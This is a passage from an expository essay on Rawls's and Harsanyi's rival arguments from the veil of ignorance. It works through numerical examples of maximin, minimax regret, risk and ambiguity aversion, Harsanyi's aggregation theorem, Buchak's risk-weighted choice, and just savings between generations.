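In his postscript, Harsanyi calls this defense "singularly inept" and scales the examples up to a whole country. The country must decide whether its doctors should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and how to divide its education budget between hundreds of thousands of gifted students and hundreds of thousands of people with severe disabilities. If moral principles change once a situation involves more than some number of people, Harsanyi asks what that number is and why it matters.

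Harsanyi is right that the number of people can't matter, but Rawls can distinguish between kinds of decision instead. Rawls's principles are for the basic structure, meaning the way major institutions assign rights and duties and divide the advantages of cooperation. They don't have to govern each decision made within those institutions. A hospital could treat the patients who will benefit most while the country sets its taxes for the benefit of the poor.

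This answers the case of the single doctor better than the case of the whole country, because a national policy on medical care affects people's prospects over their entire lives. Rawls also excludes such cases by assuming that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities are within the normal range. But then his theory leaves out, at least at first, people who are severely ill or disabled, who have some of the strongest claims to being the worst off.

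Rawls's more important reply in the 1974 paper is that the difference principle, which he calls the maximin equity criterion, and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". He promises reasons for the principle that are completely independent of the rule. If he can supply them, the example of the two jobs does not count against the difference principle. In the *Restatement*, he again denies that the choosers have to follow the maximin rule. He uses the argument from intolerable outcomes mainly against average utility on its own, and argues from reciprocity against a mixed principle like the one that selected B above.

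Suppose everyone starts with an equal share, as in A. If the society moves to B, the two higher classes gain at the expense of the people who end up with the least. Rawls thinks this is no way to treat people whose cooperation you depend on, but he would approve of the move if everyone gained.

The highest class might ask why it should give up 18 to save somebody else from losing 2, an objection the philosopher Robert Nozick raised. Rawls answers, in a passage Chung quotes, that the better-off know nobody could have a satisfactory life without social cooperation, and that they can expect others to cooperate willingly only on reasonable terms. He concludes that they should regard themselves as "already compensated" by advantages that nobody had a prior claim to.

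The argument from reciprocity supports the difference principle better than any argument from maximin, but it appeals to what people owe each other. A chooser who cares only about her own prospects would still ask whether the chance of gaining 8 or 18 is worth the risk of losing 2. Rawls can bring reciprocity back into the original position by having her consider which principles people could willingly live by, but the argument then depends on the commitment she makes rather than on how she handles uncertainty.

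### Gustafsson's coin toss

Gustafsson argues that the choosers would reject the difference principle even if Rawls is right to deny them probabilities about who they are. He thinks they can still consider hypothetical societies in which people face risks with known odds, and would have to, because the principles they choose will govern how societies distribute such risks. If a principle would make everyone's prospects worse, a chooser can see that it is bad for her without knowing who she is.

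In Gustafsson's first case, a society consists of Alice and Bob, who could also stand for two halves of a population. Under a risky arrangement, a fair coin decides which of them gets 5 and which gets 1. Under a safe arrangement, both get 2. The difference principle, applied to the final outcomes, requires the safe arrangement, because somebody is certain to end up with 1 under the risky one. But the risky arrangement gives each of them an expected value of 3, so both have better prospects under it.

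Rawls can answer this case because he compares people's expectations, not their final shares. The lowest expectation is 3 under the risky arrangement and 2 under the safe one, so he can choose the risky one. Ignoring the odds completely would be much worse. Gustafsson imagines an arrangement with a 99 percent chance that both people get 101 and a 1 percent chance that both get 1. Someone who looked only at the worst possible result would reject it for one that gives Alice 2 and Bob 3, which is less equal and, in expectation, far poorer.

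Gustafsson aims his main case at the version Rawls accepts. A society of two people can give each person 4, or it can toss a coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. After the toss, it can cancel the result and give each person 3.

Before the toss, Alice and Bob can each expect 5 from the gamble, so a society that follows the difference principle takes it. Afterward, one has 9 and the other has 1. Canceling the result would raise the lowest expectation from 1 to 3, so the principle now requires canceling. Alice and Bob each end up with 3 when they could have had 4 for certain. If the society foresees this, it will choose the certain 4 at the start. Either way, their prospects are worse than the expected 5 each would have under a principle that lets the result stand.

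A defender of Rawls could require the society to stick to the plan that was best at the outset. Gustafsson objects that there is no suitable starting point, because societies rarely have an exact founding date and generations overlap. Rawls also says that people can adopt the standpoint of the original position at any time and must always reach the same principles. But people who make the plan before the toss will want the result to stand, while people who make it afterward will want to cancel.

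Gustafsson's argument only requires the choosers to think that some gambles are worth taking, even if they aren't indifferent to risk. His example is an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000 instead of a certain $1,001.

Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that Gustafsson begs the question in favor of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. They also argue that Rawls deliberately put impartiality ahead of rationality in the original position, and that Gustafsson's cases violate its constraints of fairness. Chung (2021), in *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, calls the cases contrived and denies that they show what the choosers would do. Chung (2022) also counts Gustafsson among those who confuse well-being with primary goods, although Gustafsson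 says his numbers can stand for either.

The charge of begging the question seems too strong, because Gustafsson never adds Alice's gains to Bob's and needs only the fact that each of them can expect more. A more promising objection is that the gamble may be hard to justify to Alice if she loses the toss and has 1 while Bob has 9. The society can tell her that the gamble was in her interest beforehand, but she may reply that she never agreed to it and that she and Bob could still have 3 each. The case therefore depends partly on whether the choosers can bind people to a gamble that they later lose. Still, anyone who defends the difference principle from the choosers' self-interest has to explain why the choosers would adopt a principle that lowers everyone's expectations by 1 or 2.

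### Other rules for unknown chances

If we don't allow the choosers any probabilities, not even for Gustafsson's coin, they can still use rules other than maximin. Peres describes two such rules.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed looking at both the worst and the best outcome of each option. The chooser gives a weight w to the worst outcome and the remaining 1 − w to the best. A follower of maximin sets w at 1. On our example, the scores are

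A: 12  
B: 10w + 30(1 − w) = 30 − 20w  
C: 4w + 48(1 − w) = 48 − 44w

Under Hurwicz's rule, C has the highest score when w, the weight on the worst outcome, is below 0.75, B when it is between 0.75 and 0.9, and A only when it is above 0.9. Someone who gives the worst outcome four times as much weight as the best (w = 0.8) scores A at 12, B at 14 and C at 12.8, and still picks B. The choosers cannot work out what w should be from the veil of ignorance. The rule also counts only the best and worst positions, so C's score would stay the same if its middle class fell from 20 to 4. Ignoring the middle is a serious fault in a principle of justice, but it is no reason to prefer maximin, which also ignores the middle.

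The other rule, minimax regret, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. For each option, you work out how much less you might get than you would have got from the best alternative. You then choose the option for which this shortfall, or regret, is smallest at its largest. Suppose that people keep their rank, so that anyone in the lowest class of one society would be in the lowest class of the others too. The regrets are then as follows:

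| Your class | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 36 | 18 | 8 |

A chooser who follows this rule picks C, the society that maximin ranks last. She uses no probabilities either, and she is just as worried about a bad result. But for her a bad result means missing out on a lot, and the highest class in A misses out on 36.

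Oddly, however, minimax regret can make a chooser change her choice because of a new option that she doesn't choose. Suppose a fourth society, D, becomes available in which everyone has 23. The lowest class in C now has a regret of 19, because its members could have had 23 instead of 4. The largest regret is still 18 in B and 36 in A, and in D it is 25, so the chooser switches from C to B. Savage knew that his rule could have this effect and did not find it strange. In an example that Peres quotes, a banquet committee is about to order chicken, learns that it could have goose, and orders duck instead.

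*On Measuring Welfare ‘Behind a Veil of Ignorance’* derives maximin differently, from the vetoes that people have behind the veil. The result is maximin if every member of society can veto the acceptance of an income distribution, but a ranking by geometric mean if every member can instead veto its rejection. For three equal classes, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of their incomes, which is 12 for A, about 18.2 for B and about 15.7 for C, so B ranks first.

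Peres suspects that political philosophers have mostly ignored Hurwicz's and Savage's rules because they are less intuitive. He counts maximin's simplicity as an advantage because people with little information can converge on it more easily. Like Rawls, he also points to the caution we expect from people who decide for others. These are good practical reasons for a society to adopt maximin as a public rule, but they don't show that someone who chose B or C without knowing the chances would be irrational.

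### Choosers who dislike ambiguity

A middle course is to roughly estimate the chances without fully trusting the estimate. People who do this dislike ambiguity, like the person who preferred the coin to both election bets. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, asks what such people would choose in the original position.

Stefánsson starts from Buchak's view that the choosers should be as averse to risk as they reasonably can be. He argues that they should also be averse to ambiguity, because ambiguity aversion is a form of risk aversion. He applies a theory of choice that he developed with the philosopher Richard Bradley, which allows for both attitudes, and concludes that the choosers would adopt a form of egalitarianism. Chung reports that Stefánsson calls it Distribution-Sensitive Utilitarianism.

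If you dislike unknown chances, you have a reason to prefer a smaller gap between the top and bottom incomes, even if you care nothing about equality for its own sake. In A you get 12 whoever you are, so the chances make no difference. In B your expected income could be anything from 10 to 30, depending on the chances, and in C it could be anything from 4 to 48. The wider the gap, the more your expected income depends on chances you don't know.

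A formula much simpler than Stefánsson's shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose a chooser's best guess is that she is equally likely to be in each class, but she distrusts that guess. She gives a weight of d to the lowest income and 1 − d to the mean. A is then worth 12, B is worth 20 − 10d and C is worth 24 − 20d. She picks C if d is below 0.4, B if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and A if it is above 0.8. The value of d is 0 for Harsanyi's chooser and 1 for a follower of maximin.

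According to Chung, Stefánsson allows that one could draw a more skeptical conclusion from this kind of result. If small changes in how we model the choosers lead them to choose different principles, the veil of ignorance may be unable to settle which theory of distribution is right.

People may dislike ambiguity partly because they suspect that somebody has rigged the odds. Peres cites experiments by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) in which people minded unknown chances less once the experimenters assured them that a random process would decide the outcome without human interference. Rawls's choosers do not believe that an enemy has rigged the odds, so this suspicion should not affect them. They might still dislike not knowing the chances, but only a very strong dislike would lead them to choose A.

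## Whose attitude to risk should count, and does it measure well-being?

Harsanyi's chooser picked C from the three societies because each extra unit of income was worth the same to him. Most people are more cautious than that, and would take a smaller income for certain over a gamble with a higher average. Economists often describe this caution with a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ. If a chooser's coefficient is the same at every level of income, an income of x has a utility for him of

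x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

or the natural logarithm of x when γ is 1. At a coefficient of 0 he goes by average income. At 1, an extra unit is worth half as much to him at an income of 24 as at 12. At 7 it is worth 1/128 as much, and he would rather have 13.5 for certain than an even chance of 12 or 24.

The table gives the certain income that such a chooser would find exactly as good as an equal chance of being in each class.

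| Coefficient | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 20 | 24 | C |
| 0.5 | 12 | 19.10 | 19.95 | C |
| 1 | 12 | 18.17 | 15.66 | B |
| 2 | 12 | 16.36 | 9.35 | B |
| 6 | 12 | 12.37 | 4.98 | B |
| 7 | 12 | 11.98 | 4.80 | A |
| Limit (maximin) | 12 | 10 | 4 | A |

The societies and the equal chances are the same in every row, so changing the chooser's caution alone produces all three verdicts. He switches from C to B at a coefficient of about 0.63, and from B to A at about 6.9. As the coefficient grows without limit, the figures approach the lowest income in each society, which is what a follower of maximin uses to rank them.

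In every row except the last, the chooser maximizes average utility, as Harsanyi recommends, so the average utility principle can favor any of the three societies. Rawls accepts this. He thinks any normal person in the original position would be highly averse to risk. The average principle might then, in his view, come so close to the difference principle in practice that the difference principle is preferable because it is simpler.

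The two principles differ even for a very cautious chooser. At a coefficient of 7, he chooses B again if its lowest income rises from 10 to 10.1, whereas a follower of maximin would choose B only if that income were above 12.

Rawls also doesn't want his argument to depend on an unusually timid chooser, so he says he has to show that his principles are rational for anyone whose aversion to uncertainty about their fundamental interests is within the normal range. But if the verdict depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, we need to know what that coefficient measures and whose we should use.

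### A strong need or a taste for gambling

According to Harsanyi, Rawls objects that vNM utilities have no place in a definition of justice because they basically express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. When Rawls himself discusses average utility, he mostly uses "utility" in its older sense, the satisfaction of desire. He supposes that we can measure it without using risky choices, for instance by asking people to rank the differences between levels of satisfaction. He acknowledges that economists had largely abandoned this notion as too vague.

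Harsanyi calls the objection a misinterpretation. Economists estimate vNM utilities from choices under risk, but it doesn't follow that the utilities measure only an attitude to risk, any more than a thermometer measures only the height of its mercury. In his view, the man with the 5-dollar lottery ticket accepts bad odds because he attaches unusual importance to winning 1,000 dollars and very little to losing 5. Harsanyi also sees nothing wrong with giving someone priority for a university education partly because they want it badly, as shown by the personal and financial risks they would take to get it.

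This explanation fits a man who needs 1,000 dollars for an operation. Another man may have no special use for the money and buy the ticket because he doesn't mind long odds. Harsanyi would draw the same conclusion about both men's utilities from their purchases, though only the first has a strong need.

Harsanyi could set aside people who enjoy the draw itself, because vNM theory assumes that someone choosing between gambles cares only about the prizes and their probabilities. Caution is harder to set aside. A chooser with a coefficient of 1 prefers B to C, but there are two possible explanations. Her well-being may rise with the logarithm of her income, so that extra income does her less good the more she has. B then has the higher average well-being. Or every unit of income may do her the same amount of good, but she refuses to risk a bad life for an equal chance of a much better one. C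 then has the higher average well-being, and she still prefers B. We can't tell from her choices among these gambles which explanation is right.

So Rawls has a point that her caution in the second case differs from how much good an income does her. But "a taste for gambling" describes that caution unfairly, because refusing to stake your whole life on a gamble is not like disliking roulette, and it might well matter morally.

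### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 argument seems to avoid the question, because it involves no chooser behind a veil. It assumes only that each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the vNM conditions, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent whenever everybody is.

The vNM conditions include one called independence. If you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after someone mixes the same chance of a third gamble into both. From these assumptions it follows that

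society's utility = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + a constant

where U₁ is the first person's vNM utility and a₁ is a fixed weight.

The assumption about shared indifference allows negative weights, so society might count somebody's gain as a loss. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato gives further conditions that rule this out. The weights can't be negative if society ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever everybody does. They are all positive if society also prefers a gamble that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. If each person has a preference between some two gambles that everyone else ranks equally, the weights are also unique, apart from a common scaling factor.

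Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. It concerns a society of two people, Antoinette and Bernard. They set each person's utility at 0 for that person's worst outcome and 1 for the best. They set society's utility at 0 when both people have their worst outcome and 1 when both have their best. V(a, b) is the value to society of Antoinette getting something with utility a to her and Bernard getting something with utility b to him.

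Now compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, Antoinette gets a and Bernard gets b if the coin lands heads, and both get 0 if it lands tails. In the second, heads gives Antoinette a and Bernard 0, while tails gives Bernard b and Antoinette 0. Antoinette has an even chance of a or 0 in both gambles, so she is indifferent between them. Bernard is indifferent for the same reason, so society must be too:

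½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

Since V(0, 0) is zero, V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

It remains to find the two terms on the right. Antoinette's scale is constructed so that she is indifferent between having a for certain and having her best outcome with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Bernard gets 0 in either case, society must also be indifferent, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bernard. If w stands for V(1, 0) and v for V(0, 1), then

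V(a, b) = wa + vb

which is the weighted sum. The addition comes from the rule of expected utility, and the assumption about shared indifference extends it from one person's prospects to a distribution between people.

An egalitarian can object to the comparison of the two coin tosses. If a and b are equally good, the first toss leaves Antoinette and Bernard equally well off however it lands, while the second is certain to leave one worse off than the other. Someone who thinks this inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first toss, although neither Antoinette nor Bernard does. To be consistent, this person has to deny that society must be indifferent between gambles whenever everyone in it is, but can still accept that principle for outcomes that are certain.

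In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that society's preferences satisfy the vNM conditions. Suppose there is one dose of a drug, and giving it to Antoinette would be as good as giving it to Bernard. Many people think tossing a coin would be fairer than simply giving it to Antoinette. But if society's preferences satisfy the vNM conditions and depend only on who ends up with the drug, the coin toss can't be better.

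The theorem also doesn't make the weights w and v equal, whereas utilitarians traditionally give everyone the same weight. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, reports Sen's demand that the weights not depend on the utility functions. Harsanyi works with one fixed set of utility functions, so he cannot state the requirement that the ranking stay the same if Antoinette and Bernard exchange theirs. Mongin proves a version of the theorem that covers every possible set of vNM utility functions, with weights that stay the same from one set to another. If the ranking must also treat people symmetrically, the weights are equal. But equal weights are meaningful only if one unit of Antoinette's utility is comparable with one unit of Bernard's, and their choices alone don't establish this.

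### What does the sum add up?

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but called the result "primarily a representation theorem". Harsanyi had shown that one can write society's ranking as a sum of certain numbers. Sen objected that these numbers only describe people's choices among gambles, so Harsanyi had not shown that their sum measures total well-being.

Suppose the figures for A, B and C are levels of well-being instead of incomes, and that everyone chooses between gambles by the expected logarithm of their well-being. The vNM utilities are then these logarithms, which average about 2.48 for A, 2.90 for B and 2.75 for C. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula ranks B first, but a utilitarian who adds up well-being ranks C first, because average well-being is 24 in C and 20 in B.

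The economist John Weymark argued in 1991 that even the addition depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Instead of adding the logarithms, we could multiply the original figures, which gives 1,728 for A, 6,000 for B and 3,840 for C. This ranks the societies in the same order, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. So we can't tell from the ranking alone whether society adds the logarithms or multiplies the levels of well-being.

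Someone who ranks B first in this example is a prioritarian. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem by itself does not rule out prioritarianism. They think the theorem still matters because it connects caution about one's own well-being with concern about inequality. Under Harsanyi's assumptions and equal treatment, you cannot rank B above C for society and also hold that the best gamble for a person is always the one with the highest expected well-being.

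Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism needs the claim about gambles that philosophers call Bernoulli's hypothesis. The philosopher John Broome points out that it is implausible at first sight, since it implies that an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it is just as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defense. If all of Harsanyi's other assumptions hold and we treat people impartially, the same attitude to risk must be correct for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. That might be a reason to pick neutrality if we had to pick one attitude, but it doesn't show that a cautious person is mistaken about what is good for her.

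Broome and Hilary Greaves, another philosopher, have suggested that there may be no independent fact about how much better one life is than another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain this with boxes in a warehouse. You can see which of two boxes is bigger by checking which one fits through the door. But if someone says that a box is "twice the size" of another, they could mean that its sides are twice as long, or that its faces have twice the area, or that it has twice the volume. If well-being is like this, we may choose what counts as an equal step of well-being, and we could choose equal steps of vNM utility.

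In the example, the logarithms would then be the true measure of well-being, and B would have the highest average after all. This answers Sen's objection, but it makes Harsanyi right by definition. The utilitarian and the prioritarian would also rank the three societies in the same order and disagree only about which numbers to call well-being.

Another possible definition comes from health economists, who sometimes ask how many years in a poor state of health are as good as one year in a good state. If the answer is four, the poor state scores a quarter. On this definition, Harsanyi would again have to show that people's choices between gambles follow their well-being.

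Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without using gambles to define well-being. They imagine an observer who is already a utilitarian about outcomes that involve no risk, and who ranks them by adding up measures of each person's well-being. These measures come from a source other than gambles and agree with each person's own ranking of the outcomes. Fleurbaey and Mongin then assume that the observer can extend the utilitarian ranking to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions.

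By the aggregation theorem, the extended ranking must follow a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities. So the observer has two sums, one of well-being and one of vNM utilities, that rank outcomes that involve no risk in the same order. If people's levels of well-being can vary continuously and independently of each other, the two sums can agree only if each person's vNM utility is a linear function of their well-being, as Fahrenheit is of Celsius. In that case, vNM utilities measure well-being.

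If people choose by the logarithm of their well-being, a utilitarian about certain outcomes can't meet Harsanyi's conditions for gambles. Someone who adds up the well-being of two people is indifferent between 12 for each, 4 for Antoinette with 20 for Bernard, and 20 for Antoinette with 4 for Bernard. A weighted sum of logarithms scores the last two the same only if the weights are equal. But with equal weights, 12 for each scores higher, because 12 × 12 is 144 and 4 × 20 is only 80.

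A utilitarian could respond by giving up one of the conditions. Suppose Antoinette and Bernard can each have a well-being of 12 for certain, or toss one coin that gives both of them 4 or both of them 22. Both prefer the certain 12. A utilitarian who maximizes expected well-being would toss the coin, because it gives each of them 13 on average, and so would overrule a preference they both share.

Fleurbaey and Mongin say Harsanyi could not consistently reject their assumption as irrelevant to utilitarianism, and they know of no other utilitarian theorist who would reject it on that ground. They are right about Harsanyi, who takes people's own preferences as the guide to their good. Someone who thinks people can be too cautious for their own good has less reason to accept the assumption. Fleurbaey and Mongin also allow that the weights may be unequal. They claim only to have answered the charge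 that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, not to have proved utilitarianism true.

### Choosing as somebody else

When people differ in their attitudes to risk, a chooser who keeps his own behind the veil will reach a verdict that depends on who he is. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.5 he picks C, and with 7 he picks A. Rawls therefore hides the choosers' attitudes to risk from them. Harsanyi instead has the chooser adopt each person's attitude in turn, along with that person's tastes.

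Rawls doubts that this chooser's calculation makes sense. In an ordinary gamble, one person judges all the prizes by one set of aims. Harsanyi's chooser judges each prize by the aims of a different person, so he chooses "as if he has no aims at all which he counts as his own". Rawls says we can easily imagine ourselves in someone else's job or house, and can ask whether some of their traits would make us better off, given our own plans. But to evaluate another person's entire way of life, we have to use either our aims or theirs, and the results may differ sharply. For example, a monk's life might be worth a great deal by the monk's aims and very little by a racing driver's.

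Harsanyi's answer comes from his theory of how we compare people's utilities. He assumes that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If I had your biological inheritance and had lived your life, I would presumably have your utility function. So to compare my utility with yours, I compare the utility I have now with the utility I would have if I had your background and your place in society. Harsanyi says we could make this comparison without error if we had full knowledge of the laws and of both people.

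We compare different people's well-being with a good deal of error, but we can't avoid doing so. We decide which friend needs our time most urgently, and officials decide which group would benefit most from the government's help. Harsanyi adds that competent observers often agree about such cases.

He also complains that Rawls criticizes only two artificial methods and ignores this one. The first treats the smallest difference each person can notice as equal for everyone. The second gives everyone the same score for their best possible level and the same score for their worst.

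The second method is flawed because its comparison of two people's gains can depend on an income that neither of them has. Suppose Antoinette's utility is her income and Bernard's is the logarithm of his. If we score each of them 0 at an income of 4 and 1 at an income of 48, a rise from 10 to 30 is worth 0.45 to Antoinette and 0.44 to Bernard, so she gains slightly more. If we move the top of both scales to an income of 100, the same rise is worth 0.21 to her and 0.34 to him, so he gains more.

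Psychological laws would avoid this if utility is something in people's minds, such as satisfaction, that the laws could predict. Harsanyi could then compare how satisfied he would be as Antoinette and as Bernard. But if utility only summarizes what people choose, the laws predict only that he would choose like Antoinette if he had her history and like Bernard if he had Bernard's. He could not use them to work out which of the two gains more. To use the laws as he wants, Harsanyi needs vNM utility to measure something beyond choices, and Sen said Harsanyi had not shown that it does.

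Rawls allows that the choosers could agree on rules for comparing people, perhaps derived from psychological laws. He says the rules would then become part of the meaning of the utility principle, just as the list of primary goods is part of the meaning of the difference principle. Rawls and Harsanyi would each be using a common scale, and each would have to defend his choice.

Harsanyi has one more argument, which resembles his bet on the election. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he held in 1955 that people who meet his conditions must act as if they compared utilities between persons, even if they lack enough facts to do so. This may be true, but the weights in someone's moral ranking show only how much that person counts Antoinette's interests against Bernard's, not which of the two gains more.

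Even if the chooser can compare utilities, adopting everyone's attitudes does not settle how cautious he should be about the gamble over who he will be. Antoinette and Bernard each have an attitude to risks in their own lives, but neither ever has to face a gamble between being Antoinette and being Bernard.

### Buchak's cautious choosers

The remaining possibility is to stipulate one attitude for everybody. Buchak's compromise between Rawls and Harsanyi does this. It rests on a theory of choice, which she applied to the original position in 2017, that separates how much an outcome is worth from how much weight a chance of it deserves. Weithman explains the theory by first rearranging the usual calculation of expected utility. In C, the chooser is certain of at least 4. She has a chance of 2/3 of getting at least 16 more, and a chance of 1/3 of getting another 28 on top of that. Her expected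 income is therefore

4 + (2/3 × 16) + (1/3 × 28) = 24

which is the ordinary average. Buchak puts each of these probabilities through a "risk function", r, before multiplying. One of her examples is r(p) = p², which turns 2/3 into 4/9 and 1/3 into 1/9. If income again stands in for utility, the societies score

A: 12  
B: 10 + (4/9 × 10) + (1/9 × 10) ≈ 15.6  
C: 4 + (4/9 × 16) + (1/9 × 28) ≈ 14.2

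so the chooser picks B. This risk function has the same effect as giving the lowest class a weight of 5/9, the middle class 3/9 and the highest class 1/9. A chooser with r(p) = p is Harsanyi's, and one whose risk function turns every probability below 1 into zero follows maximin.

In this theory, someone can value an extra unit of income as much at an income of 48 as at an income of 4 and still be cautious about risk. Rawls and Harsanyi could then both be partly right, since people's choices would depend on how much they value the outcomes and, separately, on how they feel about risk.

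Buchak's choosers violate independence. Suppose one of them, with r(p) = p², can have 10 for certain or an even chance of 30 and nothing. The gamble scores 7.5, so she takes the 10. Now suppose a coin is tossed first, and she gets 30 if it lands heads and whichever option she chose before the toss if it lands tails. If she chose the 10, her overall prospect scores 15. If she chose the gamble, she has a three-in-four chance of 30, which scores about 16.9. She now prefers the gamble, although the coin toss added the same chance of the same prize to both options. Harsanyi would call this irrational. Buchak thinks that reasonable people may care about the overall pattern of a gamble, including how bad its worst result is. If Buchak is right, the aggregation theorem does not apply to such people.

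Buchak still has to justify making the choosers cautious, and she does so by considering how we decide for others. If a friend asks you to invest her savings and you know she likes taking risks, you may take some for her. If you don't know how she feels about risk, Buchak thinks you should choose as if your friend were as averse to it as a person can reasonably be. Buchak calls this the Risk Principle. The choosers in the original position impose risks on other people without knowing anyone's attitude to risk, so she thinks they should be this cautious too.

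This is a better reason than Rawls's appeal to what any normal person would feel, because it explains why even a bold chooser should be careful. But the choice depends on how much caution is reasonable. If r(p) is p raised to some power, the chooser picks C when the power is below about 1.65, B when it is between that and about 4.1, and A when it is higher. A power of 5, for example, gives B a value of only 11.4. Someone who thinks this much caution is reasonable can accept Buchak's whole argument and still choose A, as Rawls would.

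Chung makes the most serious objection, that Buchak does not escape Rawls's complaint about the separateness of persons. With the weights above, the lowest class's loss of 6 in a move from B to C counts five times as much as an equal gain for the highest class, but a large enough gain still outweighs it. If the highest income in C were 61 instead of 48, the chooser would pick C, and the lowest class would have 4 instead of 10 because others gained so much.

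According to Chung, Buchak replies that people may reasonably differ about the risks they take in their own lives, but that there is one correct way to weigh one person's interests against another's. Chung thinks this amounts to accepting the objection. Any view that gives everybody's interests some weight will allow such trades, and refusing them all leads back to the difference principle and Harsanyi's example of the extremely expensive treatment.

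Buchak's own reason for caution leaves a narrower problem. The Risk Principle is a good guide to gambling with a friend's savings, because the same friend might win or lose. But when a society moves from B to C, the lowest class loses and the highest class gains. Knowing how cautious to be on one person's behalf does not obviously settle how much of that person's income we may give up for somebody else.

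## Who are the choosers, and are they bound by what they choose?

Harsanyi's chooser has a 1/n chance of being each member of society, but we can't tell from the formula who the members are. They could be everyone alive today, everyone who will ever live, or everyone who might have lived if we had made other choices. Rawls must also decide who takes part in his agreement, and he admits only people who are alive at the same time. He thought an assembly of everyone who will ever live would be too fanciful to be a useful guide.

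This is why Rawls's parties could all agree to save nothing for later generations. Earlier generations have already saved or failed to save, and nothing the parties decide can change that.

### Heads of families

In the 1971 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls solved the problem by giving the parties another motive. He suggested thinking of them as heads of families, who want their nearest descendants to do well.

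Harsanyi calls this an ad hoc assumption. He argues that the difference principle, applied between generations, would require no net saving. Technological progress will probably make later generations richer even if we save nothing for them, so any saving takes from the poor to give to the rich. Rawls knew this and did not use the difference principle to set the savings rate. Harsanyi complains that Rawls assumes the parties are complete egoists everywhere else in the theory, but makes them considerable altruists where egoism gives the wrong answer.

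The difficulty arises even without technological progress. Suppose each generation has 12 to live on if nobody saves. If every generation saves 2, and this gives the next generation 3, the first generation has 10 and all later ones have 13. The difference principle rules out the plan because it takes 2 from the generation that ends up worst off. A chooser with an equal chance of belonging to each generation would accept the plan if there were more than three generations.

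"Egoists" is too strong a word for Rawls's parties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they take no interest in one another's interests as parties to the agreement, but each may care about other people and causes outside it. Still, Harsanyi is right that Rawls needed a motive that would make the parties save, and supplied one. That motive, concern for one's nearest descendants, is also weak, because it gives them little reason to save for people three hundred years from now.

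Rawls changed the argument in the revised edition so that the parties assume all earlier generations followed the principle they choose. Under the resulting just savings principle, each generation saves at the rate it could rationally expect past generations to have saved for it. In the example, a party who chooses to save nothing must suppose that she inherited nothing, which leaves her with 12. If she chooses to save 2, she can suppose that she inherited 3, which leaves her with 13. She can therefore prefer the second rule without loving her descendants, and only the first generation loses by it.

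The revision answers the charge of selective altruism, though it is still a stipulation. The party's choice can't affect what her ancestors did, but Rawls asks her to reason as though it could.

Harsanyi admits that utilitarianism has the opposite problem. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey calculated how much a society should save to maximize utility over time, and on reasonable-looking assumptions the answer can be much more than half of national income. Harsanyi thinks Ramsey's utility functions exaggerate what later generations would gain, for three reasons. New technology may make our investments useless, as railways did to the canals that the United States and some European countries had just built at great expense. Part of the pleasure of a higher income comes from having more than other people, and that part disappears when everybody's income rises. And people who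 inherit great wealth sometimes lose interest in serious work and the ability to enjoy ordinary pleasures, which could happen to a whole society.

Harsanyi says these corrections fully solve the problem without ad hoc assumptions. But he doesn't quantify any of them, so it is hard to tell whether they lower the savings rate to a third of national income or a twentieth. The claim that abundance would make people idle and unhappy is at least as debatable as the claim that parents care about their children.

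### Households and peoples

The political philosopher Susan Okin raised a different objection. She argued that the heads of families would have to be men, so that wives "go completely unrepresented". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position*, which reports her objection, replies that Rawls wrote "heads" in the plural, which can include both parents, and that the parties don't know their own sex anyway.

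This answers the charge that men are choosing in their own interest. But a party who represents a household has no particular reason to ask how its members divide their money and work. Two couples with a joint income of 20 look the same to her, even if one splits it equally and the other gives 17 to the husband and 3 to the wife. Okin also argued that because Rawls's principles do not apply inside the family, they fail to secure equal justice for women and children.

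Rawls replied that the principles still limit what families may do, since nobody loses her basic rights by marrying. He also wrote that the law should entitle a wife who raises the children to an equal share of what her husband earns during the marriage. He didn't make clear whether she could enforce this while they were still married.

Membership changes the result even more in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where Rawls uses the original position a second time to find principles for international relations. The parties now represent whole societies, and each society has the same number of representatives regardless of population. They want to keep their own institutions just. Rawls thinks they would agree on eight principles, including non-intervention, respect for human rights and a duty to assist societies whose circumstances prevent them from having decent institutions. He thinks they would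 not agree on a worldwide difference principle.

Critics such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge objected that Rawls should have included every person in the world in the original position. Parties following maximin would then have judged principles by the prospects of the world's poorest people. Under Rawls's version, a citizen of a poor country can appeal to the difference principle against her rich compatriots, but not against rich foreigners.

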